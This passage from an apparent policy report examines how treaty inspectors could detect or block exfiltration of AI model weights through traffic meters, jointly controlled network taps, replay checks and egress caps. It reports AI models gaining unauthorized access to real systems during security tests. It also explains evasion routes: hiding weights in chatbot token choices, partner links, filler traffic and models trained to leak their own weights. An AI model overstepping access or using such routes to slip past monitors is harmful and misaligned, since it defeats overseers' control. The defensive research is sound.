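Flow records can reveal a transfer that is hidden in the site's total traffic. Suppose the busy site sends 4.9 Gbit/s to a declared training partner and only 100 Mbit/s to everyone else. If the smaller stream has a daily standard deviation of 15 Mbit/s, a 1 TB transfer to an undeclared destination would raise that day's traffic in the stream about six standard deviations above the average. The same transfer had a D of only 0.2 in the combined total. To protect customers, the meter could report one total for declared partners and another for all other addresses, without listing the addresses.

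The operator could then send the weights to the partner over the declared link, where they would blend in with the synchronization traffic, and pass them on from there. Inspectors would need meters on the partner's exits too. If the partner is in a country outside the treaty, the link is practically an unmonitored exit.

For jointly training sites, the difference between outbound and inbound traffic may be a better test than either total. When two sites exchange full gradients, each sends about as much as it receives, so subtracting one total from the other removes most of the variation in that traffic. If each site sent 108 TB a day and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.1 TB, a one-way transfer of 1 TB would be ten standard deviations above normal. The 0.1 TB figure is invented, and nobody has tested the method. An operator could defeat it by bringing in 1 TB of filler on the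 same day, though that would require help from someone outside.

### Sites that volume can clear

Inspectors don't need statistics if a site's total outbound traffic during the metered period is smaller than the smallest useful copy of the model, because no complete copy could have left over the metered links in that period. For example, a site that averages 1 Mbit/s sends 54 GB in five days, which is less than the 63 GB that a 1 TB model would take up if compressed to a sixteenth of its size. This holds however slowly the operator sent the data, and even if it inflated the baseline. At a closed training site with very little outbound traffic, inspectors can therefore rule out such a transfer from volume alone, although a smaller model, an encryption key or the training code could still have left.

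At a closed site with around 50 Mbit/s of traffic, or at a small text service, traffic volume can mostly only flag a possible transfer of weights. A sudden excess of 1 TB would be a good reason to ask questions. A normal total would rule out a fast transfer of an uncompressed model, but not slower or smaller transfers. Volume can also flag a transfer at large text, image and video services if the meter reports short intervals, because a copy sent at full speed would show up in five-minute totals. Their daily totals are almost no help in detecting the transfer of a single model.

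Inspectors cannot judge a site by traffic volume alone if it trains jointly with a partner site or replicates checkpoints to one. Its ordinary daily traffic may be many times the size of the weights, and some of that traffic is weights. Inspectors would have to separate traffic to the partner from the rest and also monitor the partner's outbound connections. Otherwise, a treaty would have to restrict joint training or rely on evidence about what the data contains.

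## Network taps under joint custody

Inspectors can't clear a site by counting bytes if it exchanges terabytes with a training partner every day, or if it runs a large chatbot service whose daily traffic varies by several times the size of a model. At such sites, they need to know what the data was. A network tap could help, because it copies the signal on a link so that someone can count, hash or examine the copy.

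The hypothetical busy site sends 54 TB a day, and an extra 1 TB would be too small to distinguish from the normal daily variation. If a tap recorded this traffic in pieces of equal size and an examiner could open randomly chosen pieces, the formula for random server checks would also apply. The table shows how many pieces the examiner would need to open for a 95% chance of picking at least one from a transfer of weights.

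| Transfer | Share of the traffic in that period | Pieces to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB in one day | 1.8% | 164 |
| 63 GB in one day | 0.12% | 2,570 |
| 1 TB over 30 days | 0.06% | 4,900 |
| 63 GB over 30 days | 0.004% | 77,000 |

Daily variation in the traffic doesn't affect these numbers, and an automated examination could probably handle even the last row. But the calculation assumes that the operator can't alter the record and that the examiner can recognize a piece of a model. The designs below are meant to make both assumptions true without showing inspectors the site's secrets.

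### How a tap copies light

The simplest tap for an optical fiber is a passive splitter. In one common type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibers so that part of the light crosses from one into the other. The splitter has no chip, software or power supply. Cankaya thinks rival states could both accept such a part because either can check the glass under a microscope. An optical isolator, which lets light through in one direction only, can stop the inspectors' equipment from sending anything back into the site's network.

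The copy uses up some of the light. Engineers express the loss in decibels (dB), where f is the fraction of the light that remains:

loss = −10 × log<sub>10</sub>(f)

| Light that stays on the main link | Loss on the main link | Loss on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 70% | 1.5 dB | 5.2 dB |
| 90% | 0.5 dB | 10 dB |

A long-distance link may have only a few decibels to spare, so inspectors might have to accept a faint copy and amplify it. Inserting the splitter also interrupts the link briefly, because a technician has to unplug the fiber.

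Taps are already common outside arms control. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and record trading traffic, partly to meet legal audit rules. Until May 2026, US federal agencies at the highest level of a government logging standard had to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. In these cases, the network's owner controls the tap, whereas inspectors and an inspected state would have to share control.

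### What joint custody requires

Under joint custody, neither inspectors nor the inspected state can alter or read a device alone. The arrangement must prevent the inspected state from falsifying the record, because the operator could otherwise remove a transfer from it. It must also prevent inspectors from reading the site's secrets, because few governments would otherwise let them attach the device.

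Seals are the most familiar measure. Each side puts its own seal on the cabinet that holds the tap and checks it on every visit. A broken seal shows that someone opened the cabinet, but a well-equipped state might be able to forge an intact one. Cankaya therefore treats seals as an additional layer of protection alongside guards, cameras and random inspections.

If the recorder encrypts everything with two keys and each side holds one, neither side can read the recording without the other. A device from each side can also sign every record, so that any later change invalidates at least one signature.

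Duplicate devices make it risky to hide something in the equipment. Inspectors could bring ten identical taps and let the inspected state install one at random and take the other nine apart. If inspectors had hidden a transmitter in one of the ten, the state would have a 90% chance of dismantling that tap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar procedure, in which the inspected state scans the devices and dismantles a random sample. The paper also recommends a simple, open design that both sides have vetted.

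Joint storage means keeping the recording where both sides control access, such as in a cabinet with two locks. The recorder could overwrite data after five days unless an inspection notice arrived. That period would cover the longest interval between notice and access under the CWC. For the busy site, five days of outbound traffic is 270 TB, or about ten large hard disks.

Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent for more complex equipment. Cankaya writes that researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that rival states could both trust to verify nuclear treaties, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. Taking nine duplicates apart is therefore weak protection if nobody knows how to find the flaw. The alternative is for each side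 to rely on its own electronics and share only parts as simple as glass splitters.

### The Secure Gateway Device

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published the Secure Gateway Device, a design based on this idea. They intended it for permanent monitoring of data centers that serve language models to outside customers, not for challenge inspections.

The device sits at the site's uplink, the connection between its internal network and the outside world. Outbound data passes through the device before a gateway encrypts it, so the device can process the data unencrypted. A large site would probably need many units, perhaps one for every several thousand chips. The scheme works only if every link out of the site passes through one of these units.

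The first stage cleans the packet headers, which contain addresses and other technical information. The sender can choose some header values freely and could hide data in them. A component called an active warden overwrites these values with zeros, or with random numbers where a predictable value would let outsiders hijack a connection. It keeps a table of its substitutions so that replies still reach the right program.

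The two sides generate the random numbers together through a digital coin flip, because a side that chose them alone could hide messages in them. Each side's machine picks a number and commits to it, then both machines reveal their numbers and the device combines them. As long as one side picks at random, the other can't control the result. The machines prepare these numbers in bulk, so packets don't have to wait for them.

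The timing of packets can also carry a signal. The device therefore holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

A processor that the inspectors trust then computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets. Only the hashes go to the inspectors, over a separate fiber, while the operator keeps the contents. Each side can check the other:

- A splitter on the separate fiber gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The operator computes the same hashes from its own records and would notice if the fiber carried anything else.
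- The hashes pass through a timing stage that the operator controls, so the inspectors' processor can't signal secrets through small delays. Another splitter lets that processor confirm that the operator has not changed the hashes.

Both sides note when each hash arrives. The device doesn't send timestamps of its own, because their last digits could hide data.

A hash conceals its input only if there are too many possible inputs to try. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, inspectors could hash every token and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could guess likely sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens per message, or computing one hash for every 100 packets.

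Hashing a fixed number of packets at a time would also give a rough measure of traffic volume. If each packet carries at most 1,500 bytes, a hash of 100 packets covers at most 150 KB, and a 1 TB transfer produces at least about 6.7 million hashes.

The operator has to keep all the data behind the hashes, or be able to reproduce it exactly. For 100,000 accelerators that generate text nonstop, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year (a petabyte is 1,000 TB). Hard disks to hold a year of data would cost about €22.5 million, which they say is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Five days of data from the same site would fit on about 620 disks, costing roughly €310,000.

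### Examining selected data

To check the record, inspectors choose hashes at random and the operator has to produce the matching data. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records. The calculation uses the same formula as the table at the start of this section.

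The data then goes to a protected facility, whose design the paper leaves to other work. In a separate working draft, Cankaya sketches one inside the operator's own site, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. It has at least three small computing clusters with different hardware, software and suppliers. The operator trusts one, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts the last. An examination has five steps:

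1. Inspectors send the chosen hashes in over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching data and a description of it, such as "answer to a customer's request".
3. Each cluster checks the data against the hash and the description.
4. Each cluster repeats the computation that supposedly produced the data, then checks whether the treaty allowed it.
5. The clusters compare their conclusions and release a result only if they agree. By default, the result contains little more than the hashes.

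Repeating the computation requires fast AI chips that perhaps no one fully trusts. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple computer to control them. It sends the chips the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so a tampered chip can't just copy that result.

Cankaya would treat missing or mismatched data as a failed check. If the clusters can't reproduce a result, the cause might be a false description or a technical fault, and somebody has to investigate. A rigged cluster could also leak one bit to the inspectors each time its result differed from the others', so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults.

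### Encrypted traffic

A tap on the fiber outside the building would mostly copy encrypted data. A hash of that data would still prove exactly which bytes left, but examiners would need the key to read them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise notes that taps inside a computing cluster are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or someone shares the key.

The Secure Gateway Device avoids much of this problem by hashing data before the gateway encrypts it. If a site also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version. The operator must then store each session's key so that the protected facility can decrypt the data later, when the key no longer protects a live connection.

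Modern web encryption normally uses a temporary key for each session and then discards it, so an operator would have to change its software to store the keys. The stored keys would also be a target for theft. An operator that chooses its keys freely could also hide data in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating them by the same coin flip as the random header values.

If a file was encrypted before it reached the gateway, examiners would see only random-looking bytes, whether it was a backup, a customer's archive or a stolen model. A treaty could require the operator to give the protected facility the key to any such file, and count the file as unexplained if the operator didn't. But cloud customers often hold keys that the operator has never had. The treaty would then have to either ban ordinary cloud storage at monitored sites or leave a gap through which a whole model could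 pass.

### A design that still needs testing

The Secure Gateway Device is a design that Cankaya and colleagues have simulated in software at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 1/2,500 the speed of a 100 Gbit/s link. They say the design still needs empirical validation, and they want security specialists to try to defeat it.

Cankaya and colleagues have reasonable grounds for thinking that hardware could be fast enough. In 2020, researchers at Rice University presented an active warden built on a programmable network switch. Cankaya and colleagues say such wardens can handle 100 Gbit/s. They also calculate that hashing about 410 Gbit/s would take up 13% of a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

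More recent hardware work has not settled the main questions. Cankaya reports in a 2026 draft that the engineering company Amodo Design has compared taps for signal loss, reliability and delay. The company is also studying whether passive splitters work at the signal rates of very fast links, which Cankaya still lists as an open question. According to the draft, nobody has yet built an active warden directly into the circuits of a reprogrammable chip, though such a warden should be harder to subvert through its supply chain than a commercial switch. Cankaya also leaves open how to install and power the taps securely, and how to raise a trustworthy alarm if the two sides' processors disagree.

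### Taps inside the site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes taps deeper inside the data center that would record random samples of the data passing between server racks, servers or possibly individual chips. Inspectors would check whether the samples matched the work the operator had declared. These taps could reveal a forbidden training run that sent no data out of the building, which a device at the uplink would miss.

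Internal taps are also much harder to build and use. At 100 GB per second, a single tap would fill a 1 TB disk every ten seconds. Recording all traffic between individual chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. According to the paper, showing from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

A third proposal, from Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is closer to the Secure Gateway Device. They suggest installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and building a separate data center, verified by both sides, where both could analyze confidential data. Cankaya and colleagues credit them with the idea of "digital perimeters", which commit the operator to a record of a cluster's traffic.

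Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya's goal is a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, but so many parts are untested that the five-year estimate is more believable.

Taps at the exits are the better choice when inspectors are investigating whether a model has left the site, because they monitor outbound traffic directly and there are far fewer links to cover. Internal taps would be more useful to inspectors who suspect secret training, if they can be made to work.

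### Data hidden in a model's answers

Even a perfect device at the uplink would let some hidden data through. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token and picks one partly at random. An operator that controls these choices could hide data in ordinary-looking answers. The warden can't remove the hidden data without changing what customers receive.

The main defense, described in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), is to replay a sample of answers on a trusted computer. Software makes its "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, so if the trusted computer runs the same model with the same request and seed, it should choose almost the same tokens. The match isn't perfect because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they organize the calculation. A cheater can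 hide data only in deviations small enough to pass for these rounding differences.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the data that could leak to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, which slows a transfer by a factor of more than 200. If answers could otherwise carry 1 TB of hidden data a day, smuggling out a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

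Cankaya and colleagues convert this result to about 0.1 bits per token. Their worst case is a site with 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, where the operator controls every answer. Even with replay checks, about 40 Mbit/s of hidden data could leave the site, enough to send a 1 TB model in less than three days.

The worst case assumes about 35 trillion tokens a day, roughly 70 times the informal estimate of OpenAI's entire text output in early 2026. The table applies the same 0.1 bits per token to smaller services.

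| Tokens per day | Hidden data per day | Time for 1 TB | Time for 63 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.25 GB | 800 days | 50 days |
| 500 billion | 6.25 GB | 160 days | 10 days |
| 35 trillion (worst case) | 432 GB | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours |

At most services, an operator could therefore not use this channel to save a large model between an inspection notice and the inspectors' arrival. The operator could still use the channel to copy a compressed model abroad over several weeks, or send out an encryption key almost immediately.

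Replay checks also produce false alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four models and found that rounding differences changed at least one token in 41% to 87% of honest answers. When they raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classified as suspicious, nearly all honest traffic triggered it within 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time, so this is only one way to use their method.

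Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence over many answers and cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. Their method caught an attacker who didn't know the seeds after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. Attackers who did know the seeds sometimes went undetected for all 250 answers if they leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a service producing 100 billion tokens a day would need about 168 days to leak 63 GB.

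Both studies assume that an outsider has taken over a company's server and that the company runs the checks honestly. In a challenge inspection, the company is the suspect and knows the seeds, so the harder cases apply. Rinberg and colleagues also note that their method gives no protection if a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior. An operator that trains its own models could train one to do this, so the protected facility would have to examine the model as well as replay its answers.

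Making the answers reproducible would remove most of the room for hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that models already give identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software designed to give identical results however the requests are grouped, supposedly with little loss of speed. If operators had to use such software and log all its settings, inspectors could treat any mismatch as suspicious. Cankaya and colleagues expect that answers that aren't reproducible could carry far more hidden data than anything left in timing or in faked hardware failures, which they put at about 1 kbit a day.

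Replaying answers does not help verify traffic that no model generated, which is probably most of what leaves a closed training site. Cankaya and colleagues would have the agreement's rules limit data that nobody can check, such as detailed temperature readings.

### Taps installed before or after the notice

Taps that inspectors bring would miss the first hours after the notice, as meters would. If the inspected state agreed, inspectors could attach splitters to the outside fibers and record encrypted traffic under joint custody. Moving the taps to where the data is readable would require changing the site's internal network, which probably couldn't be done within a few days.

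Taps installed on arrival could still record or discourage a late transfer. Inspectors could read the recording only if the operator saved its session keys from the moment the taps were installed.

Taps installed months earlier would be much better, because the hashes would already cover the hours just after the notice. Suppose the busy site sent 270 TB of ordinary traffic between the notice and the inspectors' access, plus 1 TB of weights. About 810 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding part of the transfer. The operator couldn't rewrite the record, and if it had deleted the hashed data, it would fail the checks. The inspectors would have evidence of a violation, but the tap would not have stopped the transfer, and they could not get the model back.

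Sites that train a model together are the hardest to cover with network taps, and they are also where traffic volume is least informative. The Secure Gateway Device is meant for customer traffic. Cankaya says that monitoring training would require a perimeter around the whole training run, or taps fast enough for the data that chips exchange during it. If two sites exchanged full gradients for a 671-billion-parameter model every ten seconds, each would send 11.6 petabytes a day. Storing one site's outbound data would cost about €207,000 a day at the disk prices that Cankaya and colleagues assume. It would be cheaper to draw the perimeter around both sites and tap only their connections to the outside, provided that inspectors could also secure the link between the sites.

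An undeclared site would have no taps, hashes or stored session keys when inspectors arrived. The inspectors could record only traffic sent after they arrived, and the operator could stop sending any.

### Customers' data and the secrecy of communications

A tap at the exit of a large AI service would process messages from people all over the world, including citizens of states that never joined the treaty. Inspectors would not see those messages if only hashes left the site, but the operator would have to keep a complete record of the messages, perhaps for a year. That record would be valuable to hackers and to the operator's own government. Keeping it might also break the company's promises to customers to delete their data, or the European Union's rule against keeping personal data longer than needed.

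A short retention period would reduce this problem. If the operator kept the contents for 30 days and only the hashes for longer, inspectors could still examine the period around the notice. Leaving out foreign customers' data would be riskier, because an operator could disguise a transfer of weights as traffic to one of those customers.

Many countries also restrict the interception of communications. Article 10 of Germany's constitution protects the privacy of telecommunications and allows restrictions only on the basis of a law. US federal law generally forbids intercepting the contents of messages without legal authorization or the consent of at least one party, and some states require everyone's consent. A court might decide that a device that reads every packet is intercepting communications, even if only hashes leave it.

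An AI company is a party to its customers' conversations with its chatbot, so it could change its terms of service to allow the tap. A company that rents out servers is in a weaker position, because the messages belong to its tenants and their customers. According to Cankaya, one company's interception equipment is in use at roughly 100 US service providers, which shows that taps can operate under legal supervision. But existing wiretapping laws may not help much, because such equipment is normally used to carry out orders against particular people, whereas a treaty tap would cover everyone who uses the site.

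The Chemical Weapons Convention makes access subject to constitutional limits on searches, and an inspected state could use a similar clause in an AI treaty to refuse a tap. States would therefore need to pass laws authorizing the taps before any inspection. These laws could permit hashing at declared sites, limit examinations to the protected facility, and forbid police and intelligence agencies from using the stored data. Customers in other countries would still have to trust the operator's government to obey the ban on using the data.

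## Link shutdowns and caps on outbound traffic

Meters and taps can show that a model has probably left a site, but nobody can then recover the copy. Restricting outbound traffic could keep the copy from leaving, and it works without anyone knowing what the data is. If a site can send only 100 GB during an inspection, a 1 TB file can't get out, whether the operator calls it a backup, encrypts it or spreads it over a million chatbot answers. Inspectors don't have to tell a forbidden transfer from routine traffic (premise 6), so they don't need a baseline or access to customers' messages.

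A restriction on outbound traffic fails if even one fiber is left unrestricted or if a transfer finishes before the restriction begins. It also yields little evidence. If an operator tried to send a model over a link that had been shut down, inspectors might never learn of the attempt.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gives inspectors no right to close a site's exits, so it offers no direct precedent for shutting down network links. The evidence on link shutdowns and traffic caps comes from calculations and from designs that protect AI models against theft.

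### Five kinds of restriction

A link shutdown disconnects or switches off some or all outbound links for an agreed period. A one-way link lets data in but not out. An egress cap is an enforced limit on the rate or total volume of outbound data. The site can also store its outbound data and release it later. The enforcement methods and checks in the table are suggestions that combine ordinary network practice with joint custody.

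| Restriction | How it is enforced | How inspectors confirm it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Technicians unplug every link, and both sides seal the connectors | No light in the fibers, no radio signals, failed test connections | Both sides check and remove the seals at an agreed hour |
| Shutdown of selected links | The same, but only for named links | The same tests, plus meters on the links that stay up | The same, link by link |
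| One-way links | Hardware that can carry data only inward | An examination of the hardware and a failed attempt to send a test file out | Technicians restore the two-way link |
| Egress cap | A slow port or a hardware limiter under joint custody | An attempt to exceed the limit, and readings from the inspectors' own meter | A timer lifts the limit, or both sides remove the device |
| Held data | Outbound files go to storage with two locks | A comparison of the volumes entering and leaving the storage | The two sides release the files, or the operator takes them back |

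A full shutdown is the easiest to check, because any outbound signal is a violation. It also blocks commands from outside to wipe data. It does not stop the machines inside from computing or staff from walking out with storage devices. Even a full shutdown needs exceptions, such as fire alarms and telephones. Under the CWC text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the accusing state's observer may communicate with that state's embassy throughout the inspection, and the inspected state must provide the means to do so.

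Inspectors should test a shutdown instead of relying on the network drawings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the AI company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because another company had misconfigured the test environment. People who want to isolate a system can fail by accident, so inspectors can't assume that a suspect's staff have isolated theirs correctly.

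Shutting down selected links is less disruptive than shutting down all of them, but routers usually send traffic over another path when one fails. If a site has ten 100 Gbit/s links and technicians unplug nine, the last one can still carry 1 TB in 80 seconds. A selective shutdown therefore helps only if inspectors also cap or examine the traffic on the remaining links. This approach would suit a site with one fast link to a training partner and a slow office connection.

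One-way links usually rely on a data diode, a device with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, describe an isolated AI terminal that gets its data from receive-only broadcast equipment or through certified diodes, with no return path to any outside network. A receiver with no transmitter offers more assurance than a router whose software blocks outbound packets, because the operator could change the software. The manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense advertises a diode that transfers files at up to 100 Gbit/s.

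During an inspection, an inbound-only link would let the site receive software updates and new training data. The site could not answer customers, and most internet programs would need adapting because they rely on a reply every few packets. An inbound link can also carry a command to wipe data, so inspectors who want to preserve evidence would need a full shutdown or a filter on incoming commands.

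A site can hold backups, logs and large files for a few days, but not chatbot answers. If the busy site in the earlier example could hold all its outbound traffic, 54 TB a day, it would fill 189 TB of storage in 84 hours. The two sides must also agree beforehand what happens to the held files. Releasing them unexamined when the inspectors leave would only delay a transfer, so they have to be checked first, perhaps in the kind of protected facility that Cankaya proposes. Files that nobody can check should stay on the site.

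### How low a cap must be

An egress cap works if the site can't send a useful part of the weights before the restriction ends. In other words, the rate multiplied by the duration must be smaller than that part:

R × T < 8 × f × V

R is the cap in bits per second, T is the duration in seconds, and V is the size in bytes of the smallest useful version of the model. f is the smallest share of that version worth sending, and 8 converts bytes to bits.

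The CWC limits the inspection period to 84 hours, or 302,400 seconds, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. Suppose that only a complete copy of a 1 TB model is useful, so f is 1. The cap must then be below:

R = 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 302,400 = 26 Mbit/s

An 84-hour restriction may be too short. The slowest CWC timetable allows 120 hours between notice and access, and the 84-hour limit on the inspection may start only once inspectors are inside. In that case, a restriction lasting from the notice until the inspectors leave would run for 204 hours. The table shows the maximum cap for each duration.

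| Smallest useful copy | 84 hours | 204 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TB | 265 Mbit/s | 109 Mbit/s | 31 Mbit/s |
| 1 TB | 26 Mbit/s | 11 Mbit/s | 3.1 Mbit/s |
| 100 GB (1 TB shrunk tenfold) | 2.6 Mbit/s | 1.1 Mbit/s | 0.31 Mbit/s |

A site that sends 1 TB of text a day needs an average of 93 Mbit/s. It could send that much under a cap that protects a 10 TB model for 84 or 204 hours, but not under any of the other caps. To meet a cap that protects a 1 TB model, it would have to cut its traffic by more than two thirds, or by 97% if the operator could also shrink that model tenfold. A closed training site that averages 50 Mbit/s is much easier to cap, since most of its traffic is logs and remote screens, which can be delayed.

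Setting f to 1 is risky because an operator could send 99% of the file during the inspection and the last 1% afterwards. A recipient with enough computing power might also be able to repair a model with some parts missing. If inspectors set f at one half, the cap for the 1 TB model over 84 hours falls to 13 Mbit/s. Data sent before the cap began also counts. If meters show that the site sent 400 GB between the notice and the start of the cap, only 600 GB remains, and the limit for a complete copy falls from 26 to 16 Mbit/s.

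The limit must also apply to all links combined, because four links limited to 26 Mbit/s each could together carry 4 TB in 84 hours.

A cap on total volume would be less disruptive than a cap on the rate, which slows the service at busy times and wastes capacity at night. With a volume cap of, say, 500 GB for the whole inspection, the site could send data as fast as it liked until it reached the cap. Even if the operator used all 500 GB in 40 seconds to send part of a 1 TB model, the rest could not leave the site. But a volume cap requires a device that counts correctly and then cuts the link, whereas a rate cap can be a physical property of the equipment.

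Inspectors could ask the operator to route all outbound traffic through a single older 10 Mbit/s network port, which can carry at most 378 GB over 84 hours. A 100 Mbit/s port can carry 3.8 TB in that time, which is too little to send out a 10 TB model but enough to send out a 1 TB one. Many modern ports can switch between speeds, so the two sides would need hardware that supports only the slow speed. A separate one-way link could carry incoming data at full speed.

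These caps only delay a transfer. An operator that still has the model can send it at full speed once the restriction ends. The delay is useful if inspectors find the model in the meantime or the parties agree on what should happen to it. Under the CWC's rule, however, the inspected state could refuse to extend the inspection, even if inspectors found something suspicious on the last day.

### Restrictions before the inspectors arrive

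Restrictions, like meters, may come too late if they start only when inspectors reach the perimeter. A treaty would therefore need a cap on outbound traffic that is either permanent or starts automatically with the notice of inspection.

A permanent cap is practical at closed training sites. To keep a complete 1 TB copy of the model from leaving in the 48 hours that inspectors might need to reach the perimeter, the cap would have to be below 46 Mbit/s. That is slightly less than the 50 Mbit/s average assumed for such a site, so the operator would have to trim its logs a little. If the model can be compressed tenfold, the cap would have to be below 4.6 Mbit/s, which would probably require the operator to work differently. At a busy site, a permanent cap has to allow for peak traffic, so it gives much less protection. If the site averages 5 Gbit/s and the cap is 7.5 Gbit/s, the spare capacity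 can carry 1 TB in 53 minutes.

A signed message from the inspectorate to a limiter at the site could trigger the restriction automatically. This would be fast enough, but it would let an international body cut off data centers in other countries, and a hacker who stole the signing key could do the same. Few governments would accept that. If the inspected state also had to sign the message, it could delay the restriction by a few minutes, which is long enough for a fast transfer.

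A compromise would be to notify the government first and require it to order telecommunications carriers to slow the site's links before anyone told the operator. The carriers' records would show when they acted. This could work against a company that had hidden a training run from its own government, but not against a state that was running the program itself.

### Upload limits in company practice

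The idea of protecting a model by limiting uploads is older than the proposals for AI inspections considered here. Ryan Greenblatt described it in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. He observed that model weights are much larger than most files worth stealing. If a company can cap the total data leaving its servers, even a thief who has hacked every machine can't send the model out quickly.

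Greenblatt imagined a data center with thick walls and a single entrance for people, power and cables. Fiber splitters would feed several independent monitors, some built from unusual hardware to avoid shared weaknesses. The upload cables would be physically incapable of high speeds, in case all the monitors failed. He gave the approach about a 25% chance of protecting weights relatively cheaply from anyone who didn't break the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defense. He said he was not a security expert and no specialist had reviewed his post.

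He was optimistic because he expected that a leading model would not write vastly more tokens in its lifetime than it has parameters. In one example, a future model with 100 TB of weights writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens. If the text could be compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, it would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

Models have since grown less than that example assumed, while their output has grown a lot. If a company generated 500 billion tokens a day, as estimated for OpenAI, its text would exceed the size of a 1 TB model after 160 days, even at 0.1 bits per token. The post's experiment with small models achieved less than 1 bit per token, but its results made 0.1 look unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the text would exceed the model's size after 16 days.

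A challenge inspection is an easier case, because the cap has to hold for days rather than for the model's lifetime. In 84 hours, the same company would send 219 GB of text at 1 bit per token, well below 1 TB.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun using egress bandwidth controls, which limit the rate of outbound traffic. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is stealing model weights. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had seriously compromised its systems would have great difficulty getting the weights out unnoticed. It also found that setting the limits forced it to work out how data flowed out of its internal systems. Inspectors could ask an operator with such controls for the resulting map of data flows, which would help them inventory the links.

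The controls were therefore in use in 2025, but the company considered them too loose to be a reliable barrier. A risk report Anthropic published in February 2026 has a section on weight security, but it is unclear how tight the limits are now.

The draft Security Level 5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further, calling for hardware-enforced rate limits around each group of machines with direct access to protected weights. Stealing the weights would then be too slow to be practical, even if nobody noticed. They assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and call for other controls where it isn't. An operator could reduce the traffic by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before sending them out. The draft doesn't say how low the limits should be. It also allows transfers on encrypted storage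 devices, which inspectors would have to forbid.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the US research organization RAND, proposes purpose-built sites that divide their systems into strictly separated parts and connect them through data diodes. RAND says operators could build these sites with proven technologies, and recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. It acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the sites unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for purposes such as national security and emergency response.

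All four examples protect an owner from thieves. In a challenge inspection, the owner itself may want the data to leave, and it can change the settings of its own limiter. A company's existing controls are therefore weak evidence about its own conduct, though they would make it harder for a single employee to send the model out. The arithmetic still applies to an uncooperative owner, but only if the inspectors help control the limiter and know every route by which data can leave.

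### Compressing text to allow a lower cap

A text service could stay open under a lower cap if its answers took up less space. Most of a streamed answer is packaging, so the first step, which requires no AI, is to send only the text to a server outside the cap and add the packaging there. At 500 billion tokens a day and 200 bytes per streamed token, this would reduce the traffic from 9.3 Gbit/s to 93 Mbit/s.

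Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how much further the text itself can shrink. In their first method, the sender and receiver run the same small language model to predict each next token. The sender transmits only what the receiver needs to correct the predictions, so likely tokens take very few bits. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 0.18 of its original size. Add-ons that specialized the small model in particular topics lowered the ratio to 0.09, or to 0.10 when software had to choose the add-on from the user's request alone.

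In the second method, the large model rewrites its own solution as briefly as possible, and the rewrite is then compressed. In tests on mathematics and programming problems, this reduced the solution to about 3% of its original size.

In the third method, a small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and improves it using ten yes-or-no replies from the large model. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the large model's side can run the same small model to work out what it would ask. Only ten bits leave the site for each answer, or 0.06% to 0.4% of a full response.

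The next table applies these ratios to a site that sends 1 TB of bare text a day.

| Method | Ratio | Average rate | Total in 84 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 93 Mbit/s | 3.5 TB |
| Shared small model | 0.18 | 17 Mbit/s | 630 GB |
| Shared model with topic add-ons | 0.09 | 8.3 Mbit/s | 315 GB |
| Brief rewrites | About 0.03 | 2.8 Mbit/s | 105 GB |
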